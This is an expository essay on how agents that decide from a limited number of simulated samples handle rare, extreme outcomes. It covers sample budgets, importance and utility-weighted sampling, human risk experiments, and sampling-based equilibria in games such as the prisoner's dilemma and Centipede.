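If p²U is below c, the best budget is zero. The first sample finds the prize with probability p, and finding it is worth pU, so the first sample is worth p²U. Every later sample is worth less, because an earlier one may already have found the prize.

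If p = 0.001, U = 10,000,000 and c = 0.01, the first sample is worth 10 units, which is 1,000 times c. The best budget is 1,000 × ln(1,000) ≈ 6,900 samples, which uses 69 units in total. The planner still misses the prize in one run in 1,000, so it loses another 10 units on average, compared with 10,000 if it drew no samples.

In the standard example, by contrast, where the lottery is worth 9 units more than the certain payment, the best budget at the same cost per sample is zero. The first sample is worth 0.001 × 9 = 0.009 units, slightly less than the 0.01 it costs. If a faster computer cuts the cost to 0.0001, the best budget rises to 1,000 × ln(90) ≈ 4,500 samples. Whether sampling costs justify neglecting the lottery can therefore depend on the computer's speed.

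They can't justify a fixed threshold, however. At the best budget, the chance of a miss is c / (p²U). The planner finds the prize in most runs only if this chance is below 1/2, so p must be above √(2c/U). With c = 0.01, the thresholds are as follows.

| Prize U | Threshold | Expected gain at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 707 | 14 |
| 1 million | 1 in 7,071 | 141 |
| 100 million | 1 in 70,711 | 1,414 |

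A prize 100 times as large lowers the probability threshold by a factor of ten. An agent with a de minimis rule like Buffon's would keep the same threshold whatever the size of the prize. The planner also gives up larger expected gains as prizes grow, because rarer prizes take more samples to find.

### Promises that demand more computation

For any fixed p, the best budget rises with U, slowly but without limit. In the example with 10 million units, each further tenfold increase in the prize adds 1,000 × ln(10) ≈ 2,300 samples.

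The best number of samples grows faster with U if someone else chooses p as well as U. For a given U, this number is largest when ln(p²U/c) = 2, where it is about 0.74 × √(U/c). A promise 100 times as large can therefore require ten times as much computation, though it takes no more effort to make. With c = 0.01 and a million samples per second, a promise of 10^25 units could occupy the planner for about nine months.

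Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, prove a general upper limit on how much an agent should compute. Under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility the agent gives up for each computation. The value of perfect information is the agent's average gain from learning every option's utility before choosing.

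Hay and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the maximum number of simulations small in one of their cases. In that case, the agent chooses between a known payoff and an option that succeeds or fails with an unknown probability, with all probabilities equally likely beforehand. If each simulation reduces utility by c, the agent should never run more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 22 if c is 0.01. If success is worth U instead of 1, the maximum becomes U/(4c) − 3, or about 250 million simulations for a prize of 10 million with the same c. If utilities have no upper limit, a large enough promised prize can justify any amount of computation.

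Even with small stakes, the best policy may have no upper limit on the number of simulations for a single decision. In another example from Hay and colleagues, the agent compares an option that succeeds half the time with one that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, both equally likely. If the penalty for each simulation is small enough, the agent should continue whenever the second option's simulated successes and failures are level or differ by one. From a tie, the next two simulations lead back to a tie with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9 (they give 1/3). The chance that the agent is tied after every second simulation up to the twentieth, and so still has to continue, is about 0.03%. The probability of such a run falls exponentially with its length, so the average number of simulations is finite.

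### Choosing a budget without knowing the prize

The formula for the best budget is circular because it requires p and U, which the planner was supposed to learn by sampling. A planner that already knows p = 0.001 and U = 10,000,000 can multiply them to get 10,000 and take the option without drawing any samples.

Estimating p and U from a small trial sample doesn't solve the problem. With 100 trial samples, the planner misses the prize in 90% of runs, and it then stops because it estimates that there is nothing to find. If the prize appears once, the planner estimates p at 0.01, and the formula gives 100 × ln(100,000) ≈ 1,150 samples, even though the planner has already found the prize. The planner can't rely on how hard the choice seems either, because small samples tend to exaggerate the difference between options.

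The same difficulty arises when a language model generates several answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the user receives the best one. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) examines when to stop generating. If the distribution of scores is known, the best rule is to stop at the first score of at least τ, where τ is the best score so far at which one more answer would improve it by c on average. For exponentially distributed scores with mean μ, this gives τ = μ × ln(μ/c). With μ = 10 and c = 0.01, τ is about 69.

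The distribution is usually unknown, so Kalayci and colleagues' method estimates the stopping point from the scores it has seen. In tests, it matched the quality of a fixed number of answers while generating 15–35% fewer. But they point out that no stopping rule can keep its losses within a fixed limit for every possible distribution, so they assume that the scores belong to a known family of distributions. Under an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, the probability of a score above 10 million is e^(−1,000,000). An agent that assumes this family and sees only ordinary scores will stop sampling long before it discovers a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a score.

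The agent could think harder about which budget to choose, but then it has to decide how long to think about that. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, illustrates this regress with retirement savings. One can ask how much to save, how to deliberate about saving, how to choose a way of deliberating, and so on. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed stopping at some level and settling for a satisfactory result. Thorstad objects that a satisfactory result isn't guaranteed, and that deciding what counts as satisfactory can take further deliberation.

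Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately. An agent faces only the levels at which it has options, usually the first few, and at each of them the rational choice is the one with the highest expected utility. An agent can therefore deliberate rationally and still act irrationally. In the standard example with c = 0.01, it is rational to draw no samples but irrational to take the certain unit. This explains how both judgements can be true, but it doesn't give the planner p or U.

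Russell and Subramanian propose a more practical solution in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Because working out the best computation for a decision is often harder than the decision itself, they suggest that the designer choose the program that performs best across all the situations it is likely to meet, given the computer it runs on. The program then doesn't have to work out a new budget for every decision.

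Suppose that one decision in 100 contains a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 million units, and that the program can't tell which decisions these are without sampling. If each sample costs 0.01, the expected loss per decision is

0.01 × 10,000 × e^(−0.001n) + 0.01n

The best fixed budget is 1,000 × ln(10) ≈ 2,300 samples per decision, with which the program misses the prize in 10% of the decisions that contain one. To calculate this budget, the designer still must know roughly how common and how large such prizes are, but can learn this from past decisions instead of the program's own samples.

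If the number of samples is fixed, nobody can make the program compute for longer by promising a larger payoff. But the program also can't draw more samples when a larger payoff is real. It would miss an outcome with a 1 in 100,000 chance in 98% of runs, however large the payoff.

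## Choosing which outcomes to simulate

A planner with a fixed number of samples can still find rare outcomes if it draws them more often than they occur, as Vul and colleagues suggested for high-stakes states. This oversampling would make rare outcomes look too common, so the planner also has to correct for it when it averages the samples.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the planner draws each outcome o with a chosen probability q(o) instead of its true probability p(o), and multiplies the outcome's utility by the weight p(o) / q(o) before averaging. An outcome drawn a hundred times too often counts for a hundredth as much, so the estimate is still right on average.

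Suppose that, in the standard example, a planner with ten samples draws the prize half the time. The prize's weight is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so each prize drawn adds 0.002 × 10,000 / 10 = 2 units to the lottery's average. Five prizes, the average number, give the true value of 10. One prize is enough for the lottery to beat the certain unit, and the planner misses the prize in only one of 1,024 runs, compared with 99% of runs for an ordinary planner with ten samples. If the prize is only 500 units, each one drawn adds 0.1. The average then can't exceed 1, so the planner never takes the lottery, which is now worth less than the certain unit.

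A common variant, self-normalised importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. The planner then needs only the relative probabilities of the outcomes, but its estimates are biased when n is small. In this example, the planner still takes the good lottery in 99.9% of runs, but it also takes the bad one in 17% of runs, the runs where at least seven of the ten draws are prizes.

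### Utility-weighted sampling

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, ask which outcomes a mind with little time should simulate. They use the self-normalised variant and look for the q with the smallest expected squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. As n grows, the squared bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n² and the variance only in proportion to 1/n. They therefore minimise the variance, which gives

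q(o) ∝ p(o) × |Δu(o) − E(Δu)|

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Δu(o) is how much better one option does than the other if o happens, and E(Δu) is the expected value of that difference. The planner can't apply this formula directly, because E(Δu) is what it is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues replace it with the average from similar past decisions or, if nothing suggests which option is better, with zero:

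q(o) ∝ p(o) × |Δu(o)|

This is utility-weighted sampling for a choice between two options. The weight p(o) / q(o) is proportional to 1 / |Δu(o)|, so each simulated outcome contributes +1 if the first option does better and −1 if the second does. The planner simulates a few outcomes, counts how often each option does better and picks the one that is ahead. Higher stakes make an outcome more likely to be simulated, but all simulated outcomes count equally.

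In the standard example, the lottery does 9,999 units better than the certain payment if the prize comes up, and 1 unit worse if it doesn't:

prize: 0.001 × 9,999 = 9.999

no prize: 0.999 × 1 = 0.999

The prize therefore gets 9.999 / 10.998 ≈ 91% of the simulations, although its probability is 0.1%. If the prize grows to 10 million units, its share rises to 99.99%.

| Samples | Ordinary planner takes either lottery | Utility-weighted, prize of 10,000 | Utility-weighted, prize of 500 |
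|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 91% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 98% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 99% | 21% |
| 21 | 2% | over 99.9% | 6% |

With one sample, the utility-weighted planner gets an expected utility of 0.909 × 10 + 0.091 × 1 ≈ 9.2 from the choice with the good lottery, compared with 1.009 for the ordinary planner. When the lottery is bad, it does somewhat worse than the ordinary planner, getting 0.83 instead of almost 1.

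The majority choice is always the option with the higher expected utility, even with a single sample. Let G be the sum of p(o) × Δu(o) over the outcomes in which the first option does better, and L the absolute value of the same sum over those in which it does worse. The first option wins a simulation with probability G / (G + L), which is above one half exactly when G is larger than L, and G − L is the difference in expected utility. For example, Efron's dice no longer produce a cycle. Die B now beats die A in 60% of single simulations, whereas A used to win two-thirds of them.

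There is no longer a threshold on probability. A 1 in a billion chance of 10 billion units also gets 91% of the simulations, so a large enough promised payoff can take up nearly all of them, however improbable it is.

Lieder and colleagues' first formula, with the mean left in, divides the simulations differently. Suppose a gamble pays U with probability p and otherwise nothing. Its mean is pU, and the two outcomes get

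p × (U − pU) = p(1 − p)U

(1 − p) × pU = p(1 − p)U

Each outcome gets half the simulations whatever p and U are, as in the ten-sample example above. The second formula gives the same split when the alternative is a certain payment equal to the gamble's mean. In that case the count is equally likely to favour either option, and the two options have equal expected utility.

The choices are good, but the estimates behind them can be very poor. With one sample, the self-normalised estimate is the utility difference in the outcome drawn. In the standard example this averages about 9,090 units, although the true difference is 9. Lieder and colleagues accept the bias because the sampling rule that causes it also reduces the variance, which they consider more important for good decisions. The bias still matters when the planner has to name a price. In their simulations, the model priced a 40% chance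 of $2 above an 80% chance of $1 in 67% of cases, but chose the second gamble 49% of the time. Many people are inconsistent in the same direction.

### A rival rule for very few samples

The variance makes up most of the error only when n is large, yet the theory is about minds that draw few samples. Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, make this objection and derive a rule that takes the number of samples into account. It minimises an upper bound on the whole error. With d standing for the distance from the mean, Δu(o) − E(Δu), the rule is

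q(o) ∝ p(o) × |d| × √(1 + 1 / (|d|√n))

When d or n is large, the square root is close to 1 and the rule is nearly the same as that of Lieder and colleagues. When both are small, it gives ordinary outcomes more simulations than their rule does.

A planner might face a choice between a 1% chance of 100 units and a guaranteed 1 unit. Under Lieder and colleagues' rule, it takes the gamble half the time, however many samples it draws. Under the rival rule, it takes the gamble in 42% of runs with one sample, 68% with two, and about 50% with very many.

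The two accounts also explain human risk attitudes differently. People tend to prefer a small chance of a gain to its expected value, but prefer the expected value to a large chance of a gain. For losses, both preferences reverse. Lieder and colleagues reproduce this "fourfold pattern" by adding random noise to every utility. In a choice between a 1% chance of $100 and a certain $1, the noise reverses the $1 disadvantage of losing about 48% of the time, but almost never reverses the $99 advantage of winning. The count therefore leans towards the gamble. Nobandegani and colleagues reproduce the pattern with two samples and no noise, using prospect theory's curved utility function.

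If Lieder and colleagues are right, more thinking should make these inconsistencies worse, because the noise can act in the same direction in each additional simulation. Nobandegani and colleagues predict that people who simulate one outcome will make nearly the same choices as people who simulate many. An experiment that varied how long people think could test the two predictions against each other.

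The rival rule also has a weakness, because it depends on the unit of utility. In the standard example with one sample, the prize gets 88% of the simulations when its utility is measured against the certain unit. Dividing every utility by 100 lowers that share to 50%, even though the agent's preferences stay the same.

### Do people simulate this way?

If extreme events come to mind too often, people should overestimate how common those events are. Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths (2014) tested this in *The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making*, the study that first proposed utility-weighted sampling. They asked 100 people online how many of 1,000 American adults had experienced each of 39 events in the past year, such as a headache or the death of a partner. Participants also rated how extreme each event was. The more extreme the event, the more they overestimated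 its frequency (rank correlation 0.53). A repeat of the study in the 2018 paper, with bonuses for accuracy, found a correlation of 0.46. Participants overestimated the frequency of murder by a factor of 159 and underestimated that of headaches by 4%. But the extreme events on the list were also rarer, and people may overestimate the frequency of anything rare.

Experiments by Madan, Ludvig and Spetch avoid this problem by making the extreme and moderate outcomes equally common. Participants chose repeatedly between pictures of doors and learned from the results. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave 40 or 0 with equal probability. Two more doors offered the same amounts as losses. Most people later thought of the gain or loss of 40 before the 0.

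Choices show a similar bias. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (2011), Ludvig and Spetch found that people who learn about 50/50 gambles from experience take more risks with gains than with losses. People who read the probabilities instead do the reverse. Ludvig, Madan and Spetch then ran four experiments that varied which outcomes were the best and worst on offer. People took more risks when a gamble included the best outcome in the experiment than when it included the worst, even if every outcome was a gain. According to *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* (2026), many studies have since found this extreme-outcome effect.

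Utility-weighted sampling predicts the effect if people measure extremity from the average outcome in the experiment. When the experiment includes both gains and losses, that average is about 0, so people would simulate the outcome of 40 nearly every time and the outcome of 0 hardly ever. They would simulate the two equally often if the experiment included only gains, because the average would then be 20. Lieder and colleagues fitted the model, with two samples per decision and a large amount of noise, to all four experiments. Its predictions correlated with the observed choices at 0.73.

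The evidence is weaker for choices with stated probabilities. Lieder and colleagues fitted utility-weighted sampling to one set of problems from a prediction competition, where ten samples gave the best fit, and tested it on 60 others. Its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.084 for prospect theory and about 0.012 for the two best models. But prospect theory correctly predicted the majority's choice in 93% of the problems, compared with 87% for utility-weighted sampling.

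The model also depends on noise to explain the Allais paradox, a violation of expected utility. Most people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and most people then prefer the chance of $2,500. Without noise, and with each dollar worth the same, the simulations in the first choice favour the gamble by 0.33 × 100 = 33 to 0.01 × 2,400 = 24. The noise often reverses the small $100 advantage, so the model picks the certain $2,400 in 56% of runs. In the second choice it picks the $2,500 option in 50.4% of runs, a far smaller reversal than people show.

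### Outcomes that are both rare and extreme

People who learn from experience usually choose as if they gave rare outcomes too little weight, which seems to contradict utility-weighted sampling. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) tested rarity and extremity together in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*. In their study, 250 students made 288 choices each and saw the results of both options every time. The rare outcome was extreme for one group and an unremarkable 0 for the other. The certain option always equalled the gamble's expected value.

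| Gamble | Certain option | People who took the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of +40, otherwise 0 | +4 | 24% |
| 10% chance of −40, otherwise 0 | −4 | 79% |
| 90% chance of +40, otherwise 0 | +36 | 91% |
| 90% chance of −40, otherwise 0 | −36 | 7% |

In all four cases, most people chose as if they neglected the rare outcome, but they neglected it less when it was extreme. In the first row, 76% avoided the gamble, compared with 93% in the last. Utility-weighted sampling alone predicts the wrong choices in the first two rows. With an average outcome near 0, the simulations would mostly be 40s, so people would take the rare gain and avoid the rare loss.

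An ordinary planner with three samples takes the first gamble in 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of runs, close to the observed 24%. Mason and colleagues matched the overall pattern better by keeping three samples but increasing the chance of drawing extreme outcomes by 5%. For these choices, people resemble an ordinary planner with a small bias towards extremes.

Lieder and colleagues reply that memories fade. In their learning model, each experience strengthens the memory of its outcome in proportion to how surprising it was. The memory then weakens until the outcome occurs again, so memories of rare outcomes have more time to fade. For repeated choices from experience, the model correctly predicted which option was more popular in 90% of the test problems. However, it has seven adjustable parameters, which make it much more flexible than the simple sampling rule.

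### Planners that oversample danger

Engineers have used importance sampling in planners for about a decade. Luo, Bai and colleagues first presented IS-DESPOT in 2016 and describe it in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (2020). It works like the DESPOT planner but draws dangerous scenarios more often and reweights them.

Their simplest test has a tiger behind one of two doors. The agent can open a door or pay 1 unit to listen for the tiger first. The tiger is behind the right-hand door with probability 0.01, and opening that door then costs 10,000 units. Opening a door without the tiger earns 10. Because the value of a state is itself uncertain until the planner simulates what follows, Luo and colleagues draw states in proportion to

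p × √(mean² + variance)

where the mean and variance are those of the total reward from that state onwards. This comes to about 0.99 × 5.1 ≈ 5.1 with the tiger on the left and 0.01 × 756 ≈ 7.6 with it on the right, so the dangerous state gets 60% of the samples. IS-DESPOT was close to the best possible performance with 32 scenarios, while DESPOT still fell short with 500.

In a simulated minefield with about 10^49 possible states, the average result improved from −11.1 to −3.5, mainly because the robot hit fewer mines. Results improved little or not at all in a rock-sampling task, which has no rare disasters.

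Long plans are harder to reweight because the weights multiply from step to step. If each ordinary step occurs half as often in the simulation as in reality, its weight is 2, and a sequence of 20 such steps has a weight of about a million. Luo and colleagues' guarantee on the planner's error weakens in proportion to the largest possible weight.

### Knowing where to look

The planner has to know the prize's probability and size to give it 91% of the simulations. But if it knows these, it doesn't need to simulate anything, because it can tell which option is better by comparing the sums 9.999 and 0.999. Lam and Meesena use the term "curse of circularity" for a similar problem in optimisation, where good importance sampling requires knowledge of the solution it is supposed to find.

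Lieder and colleagues' learning model avoids this problem. If surprising experiences leave stronger memories, and stronger memories come to mind more often, then the agent recalls outcomes in proportion to p(o) × |u(o) − ū|, where ū is the average utility it has come to expect, without having to calculate the product. But an outcome the agent has never experienced leaves no memory. After 100 experiences with the lottery in the standard example, there is a 90% chance that the agent has never seen the prize. The threshold of about 0.69/N therefore still applies, but N is now the number of past experiences instead of the number of simulations.

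IS-DESPOT has a similar limit. Luo and colleagues estimated the means and variances for each task from 50,000 practice simulations with the ordinary planner. If a disaster occurs in one run in 100,000, there is about a 61% chance (e^(−0.5)) that none of those simulations includes it. Grouping similar states helps if the disaster resembles something the planner has already encountered.

More recent methods adjust the sampling while they search. Lam and Meesena examine algorithms that tune the sampling to the current best solution, then improve the solution and tune the sampling again. They prove that such a search can take exponentially long if it starts from a risky solution, and that starting from a sufficiently safe one avoids this. In one of their examples, a search from a safe start needed 10,000 times as many samples per step to be equally stable without importance sampling.

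*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) presents a method for estimating how often a language model produces a rare output, such as a toxic story, without a separate distribution q. During generation, the method moves samples towards partial texts that look informative about the rare event. This works only if the rare event develops in recognisable stages. The prize in the standard example comes from a single draw, so there is no intermediate stage that could show a planner it was getting closer.

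## When the other players also decide from samples

In the standard example, the prize has a 1 in 1,000 chance however many samples the planner draws. When an outcome depends on other agents who also decide from samples, the odds change with what those agents choose. *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) gives the example of a newcomer to a town who tries each road to work a few times and then sticks with the one that was best on average. A baseball game may congest the best road on a day the newcomer tries it and mislead them. Once the newcomer has chosen a road, their car adds to the traffic that later newcomers sample.

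### A population that reproduces itself

Suppose members of a large population meet in random pairs to play a game. A new member tries every action k times, each time against a new opponent, and adopts the action with the highest total payoff. It breaks ties at random. The new member is a finite-sample planner with independent draws and n = k, except that its samples come from encounters with other players.

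A payoff-sampling equilibrium, S(k), is a population state that reproduces itself. The share of newcomers who adopt each action equals the share of the population that already uses it:

w(a, α, k) = α(a) for every action a

Here α(a) is the share of the population using action a, and w(a, α, k) is the probability that a gets the best total in k trials. One of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples has two actions with these payoffs:

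| Own action | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 4 |
| b | 3 | 1 |

Let α be the share of players who use a. At k = 1, the solution takes four steps.

1. The trial of a meets a b-player with probability 1 − α. It then pays 4, which is more than b can ever pay.
2. The trial of a meets an a-player with probability α and pays 2. This beats b only if the trial of b meets a b-player and pays 1, so both things happen with probability α(1 − α).
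3. A newcomer therefore adopts a with probability (1 − α) + α(1 − α) = 1 − α².
4. In equilibrium 1 − α² = α, which gives α = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.62.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is the best one given what the others do. Here that requires α, the share of players using a, to be 3/4, where both actions are worth 2.5. At α = 0.62, a is worth 2.76 and b only 2.24, yet 38% of players use b. With two trials per action, the same method gives 1 − 2α³ + α⁴ = α, so α rises slightly to 0.64.

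Osborne and Rubinstein prove that an S(k) equilibrium always exists in games like this. The probabilities w change continuously with the population state, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem at least one state reproduces itself. They also prove that if the equilibria approach some state as k grows, that state is a Nash equilibrium. In this example, the share of a therefore approaches 3/4. But some games have Nash equilibria that no sequence of S(k) equilibria approaches.

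More sampling can leave everyone worse off. Suppose both actions give a payoff of 0 against an opponent who plays "top". Against an opponent who plays "bottom", top gives 2 and bottom gives 1. At k = 1, about 59% of players choose top, and the average payoff is 0.66. As k grows, nearly everyone learns that top is better and chooses it, so the average payoff falls towards 0.

### Why dominated actions survive

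In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two people own two books each. Each person values each of their own books at 1 and each of the other person's at 3, and decides how many to give away without any promise of a return. Giving nothing strictly dominates, because a person loses 1 for every book they give away, whatever the other person does. Yet the game has an S(1) equilibrium in which 52% give nothing, 28% give one book and 20% give both.

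Giving can look better because the newcomer tests each action on a different partner. For example, the newcomer may get 4 from giving one book to someone who also gives one, and only 2 from giving nothing to someone who gives nothing. Testing all actions on the same partner would prevent the mistake, as shared draws did in one-person choices. Even with separate partners, a dominated action is never more common in equilibrium than the action that dominates it.

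The book game has a second S(1) equilibrium, in which nobody gives anything. It is also a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that anyone who deviates alone does worse. *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Sethi, 2000) tests which of the two would last by letting each action's share of the population change at the rate w − α, where w is the share of newcomers who adopt the action and α is the share of the population already using it.

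Suppose 1% of the population starts giving books away. A newcomer who tries giving nothing will almost certainly get 2. When the newcomer tries giving one book, there is a 1% chance of meeting a giver and getting at least 4. When the newcomer tries giving two, there is again a 1% chance of meeting a giver, this time getting at least 3. About 2% of newcomers therefore become givers, twice the current share, so giving spreads and the state without giving is unstable. The state with 52%, 28% and 20% is stable.

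Sethi generalises this argument. A state in which everyone uses the same action is unstable if, whatever action a single opponent deviates to, at least two alternatives to the common action would then give a higher payoff than everyone currently gets. In games with three or more players, one such alternative is enough, because a player meets at least two opponents in each trial and so has at least two chances of meeting a deviator. In Sethi's three-player prisoner's dilemma, 28% of players cooperate in the stable state, although defecting always gives a higher payoff. Most evolutionary models assume that actions with higher payoffs spread faster, and in those models a strict Nash equilibrium is always stable.

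### The prisoner's dilemma

In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2021), in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, write the payoffs as follows:

| Own action | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −l |
| Defect | 1 + g | 0 |

The number g is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are positive, so defection strictly dominates.

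Let p be the share of cooperators. A newcomer who tries each action once chooses to cooperate only if they met a cooperator when they tried cooperating and a defector when they tried defecting. This has probability p(1 − p), which is less than p, so cooperation dies out.

With two trials per action, and g and l both below 1, cooperation wins whenever its trials meet more cooperators than the trials of defection do. In equilibrium,

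p²(1 − p²) + 2p(1 − p) × (1 − p)² = p

The first term covers two cooperators against at most one, and the second covers one against none. The solutions are p = 0, which is unstable, and p ≈ 0.28, which the population approaches from any mixed starting point. The result for other payoffs is different:

| Payoffs | Cooperation at k = 2 |
|---|---|
| g and l both below 1 | 28% |
| g above 1, l below 1 | 24% |
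| l above 1 | 0% |

If g is above 1, defecting against a single cooperator gives 1 + g, more than the 2 units from cooperating with two cooperators, so cooperation wins slightly less often. If l is above 1, cooperating with one cooperator and one defector gives a negative total of 1 − l. Cooperation can then win only if it is tried against two cooperators, which happens too rarely to sustain it.

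Rare meetings with other cooperators sustain cooperation. Suppose 5% of the population cooperates and g and l are below 1. A newcomer who tries cooperation twice meets no cooperator in about 90% of cases. In nearly all the rest, the newcomer meets exactly one, so cooperators make up half of that sample, ten times their true share. The newcomer also tries defection twice, usually without meeting a cooperator to exploit. As a result, 8.8% of newcomers cooperate, and the share of cooperators grows.

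When cooperators are rare, a sample of k trials seldom includes more than one. With one cooperator in the sample, the total payoff from cooperating is 1 − (k − 1)l, which is positive only if l < 1/(k − 1). Arigapudi and colleagues prove that defection is stable when l is above this limit and unstable when it is below. If g is also below the limit, the share of cooperators settles between 28% and 50% and is higher for larger k.

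The outcome can change abruptly with one additional trial of each action. Suppose g = l = 0.15, each action is tried k times, and the trials of cooperation meet d more cooperators than the trials of defection do. Cooperation then wins when 1.15d > 0.15k. One extra cooperator is enough when k is at most 7, but two are needed when k is 8 or 9.

| Trials per action, k | Stable share of cooperators |
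|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 7 | 39% |
| 8 | 0% |
| 9 | 0% or 16% |

With k = 9 trials, cooperation settles at 16% if it starts above about 6%, and otherwise dies out. With enough trials, cooperation has to disappear, because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

Arigapudi and colleagues compare their results with a review of 29 laboratory sessions in which people cooperated 37% of the time on average. Cooperation fell as l rose but did not depend on g, broadly as the model predicts for two or three trials. The model matches the level of cooperation less well. The median l in these sessions was 1, and with two or three trials the model predicts no cooperation when l is 1 or more. Even if every other session reached the model's maximum of 33%, the predicted average would be at most about 17%.

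### Cooperation in longer games

In the Centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. Continuing lowers the mover's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. In a version with four moves, both players end up with 4 if nobody stops, and with 0 if the first mover stops at once. But the last mover gains 1 by stopping, so the player before does better by stopping one move earlier, and the same reasoning applies back to the first move. In every Nash equilibrium, the first mover stops immediately.

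*Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics and Cooperation in the Centipede Game* (Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2019) studies populations of first and second movers who try each strategy k times. When k = 1, the state in which everyone stops immediately is unstable if the game has at least three moves. In the stable state of the four-move game, 89% of first movers continue at their first move, and 24% of second movers plan to continue even at the last move. Longer games also tend to reach the last few moves. *"Test two, choose the better" leads to high cooperation* (Izquierdo and Izquierdo Millán, 2022) reports high cooperation among players who test only two strategies and keep the better one.

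Cooperation persists at larger budgets too, without any rare encounter. With 32 trials per strategy in the four-move game, 21% of first movers stop at once, 57% stop at their second move and 21% never stop. The second mover's strategies are then worth the following:

| Second mover's strategy | Expected payoff | Share who use it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first opportunity | 2.36 | 63% |
| Stop at the second | 2.21 | 30% |
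| Never stop | 2.00 | 7% |

Never stopping is worth 0.21 less than stopping at the second opportunity, which dominates it, but the difference between two averages of 32 trials has a standard deviation of 0.37. Never stopping therefore has the higher average about 28% of the time. This is ordinary sampling error, since all the opponents' strategies are common. An agent using Tail Discounting with the matching threshold of about 2% would always stop at the first opportunity.

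Larger budgets don't bring steady convergence to the Nash prediction. With five or more trials, the state in which everyone stops immediately is stable against very small deviations. But for budgets up to 100 trials, Sandholm and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01% of starting states lead to it. At many of the larger budgets, the population cycles. With 200 trials per strategy, the share of first movers who continue at the start keeps moving between 16% and 45%.

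### Experiments with a shared resource

*Stable Sampling Equilibrium in Common Pool Resource Games* (Cárdenas, Mantilla and Sethi, 2015) tests the S(1) model on two earlier experiments, one by Ostrom and colleagues and one by Cárdenas. Participants chose how much to take from a common resource, such as a fishery, over ten rounds. They all saw tables of the payoffs beforehand and learned the group's total after each round.

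| | Ostrom and colleagues | Cárdenas |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 56, in groups of 8 | 230, in groups of 5 |
| Possible extraction | 0 to 10 | 1 to 8 |
| Nash equilibrium | 8 | 8 |
| Best average for the group | 4.5 | 1 |
| Average in rounds 1–5 | 7.56 | 5.16 |
| Average in rounds 6–10 | 7.86 | 5.31 |

In the Cárdenas experiment, a player who extracts x when the group extracts X in total receives

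60x − 2.5x² + 20(40 − X)

Raising one's own extraction from 7 to 8 increases one's payoff by 2.5 units, while each unit that someone else extracts reduces it by 20. A trial of 7 therefore beats a trial of 8 whenever the other players extract at least one unit less in total during the trial of 7. Raising extraction from 1 to 8 adds 122.5 units to the payoff, so very low levels win less often. In the data, participants likewise used every level but generally chose higher ones more often.

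The S(1) model reproduces this pattern in both experiments without any adjustable parameter. Quantal response equilibrium, a standard model, also reproduces it. In that model, players know how others behave but make mistakes, and they make a mistake less often when it would reduce their payoff more. But its error parameter has to be more than 200 times larger for one experiment than for the other. If the parameter has to be the same for both, S(1) fits better.

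A good fit doesn't show that participants followed the sampling procedure. On average, they used only four or five different extraction levels in ten rounds, so most can't have tried every level. Cárdenas and colleagues also think concern for others mattered, especially among villagers who played the same game.

### Sampling what others do

A player who knows the payoffs can observe k opponents and calculate how every action would have done against them. Every action is judged on the same draws, so such a player always defects in the prisoner's dilemma. In the game with actions a and b, a player who observes one opponent chooses b after seeing a, and a after seeing b. If a share α of the population plays a, players choose a with probability 1 − α, so in equilibrium 50% play a, compared with 62% when players test each action separately.

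The result also depends on what players infer from the sample. Salant and Cherry (2020) generalise the model to players who use statistical inference. Suppose each player starts with a belief equivalent to having seen one a and one b. After one more observation, the player estimates the share of a at 2/3 or 1/3. Both estimates are below 3/4, so a looks better either way, and 100% of players choose it, instead of 50% with the same sample size. Everyone gets 2, although a player who switched to b would get 3.

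*Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) combines such samples with random choice. After observing k opponents, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(u/η), where u is the action's inferred payoff and η is the amount of noise in the choice. Osawa shows that sampling errors shift these choices systematically, even if the errors average to zero.

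Suppose an action's inferred payoff is equally likely to be too high or too low by η/2. The error multiplies the action's weight by 1.65 or by 0.61, so the average weight rises by 13%. Osawa calls this a variance premium because it favours actions whose inferred payoffs vary more relative to the others. With two actions and payoffs from random pairwise matches, the worse action benefits. Danenberg and Spiegler (2025) discuss a similar bias in a different setting.

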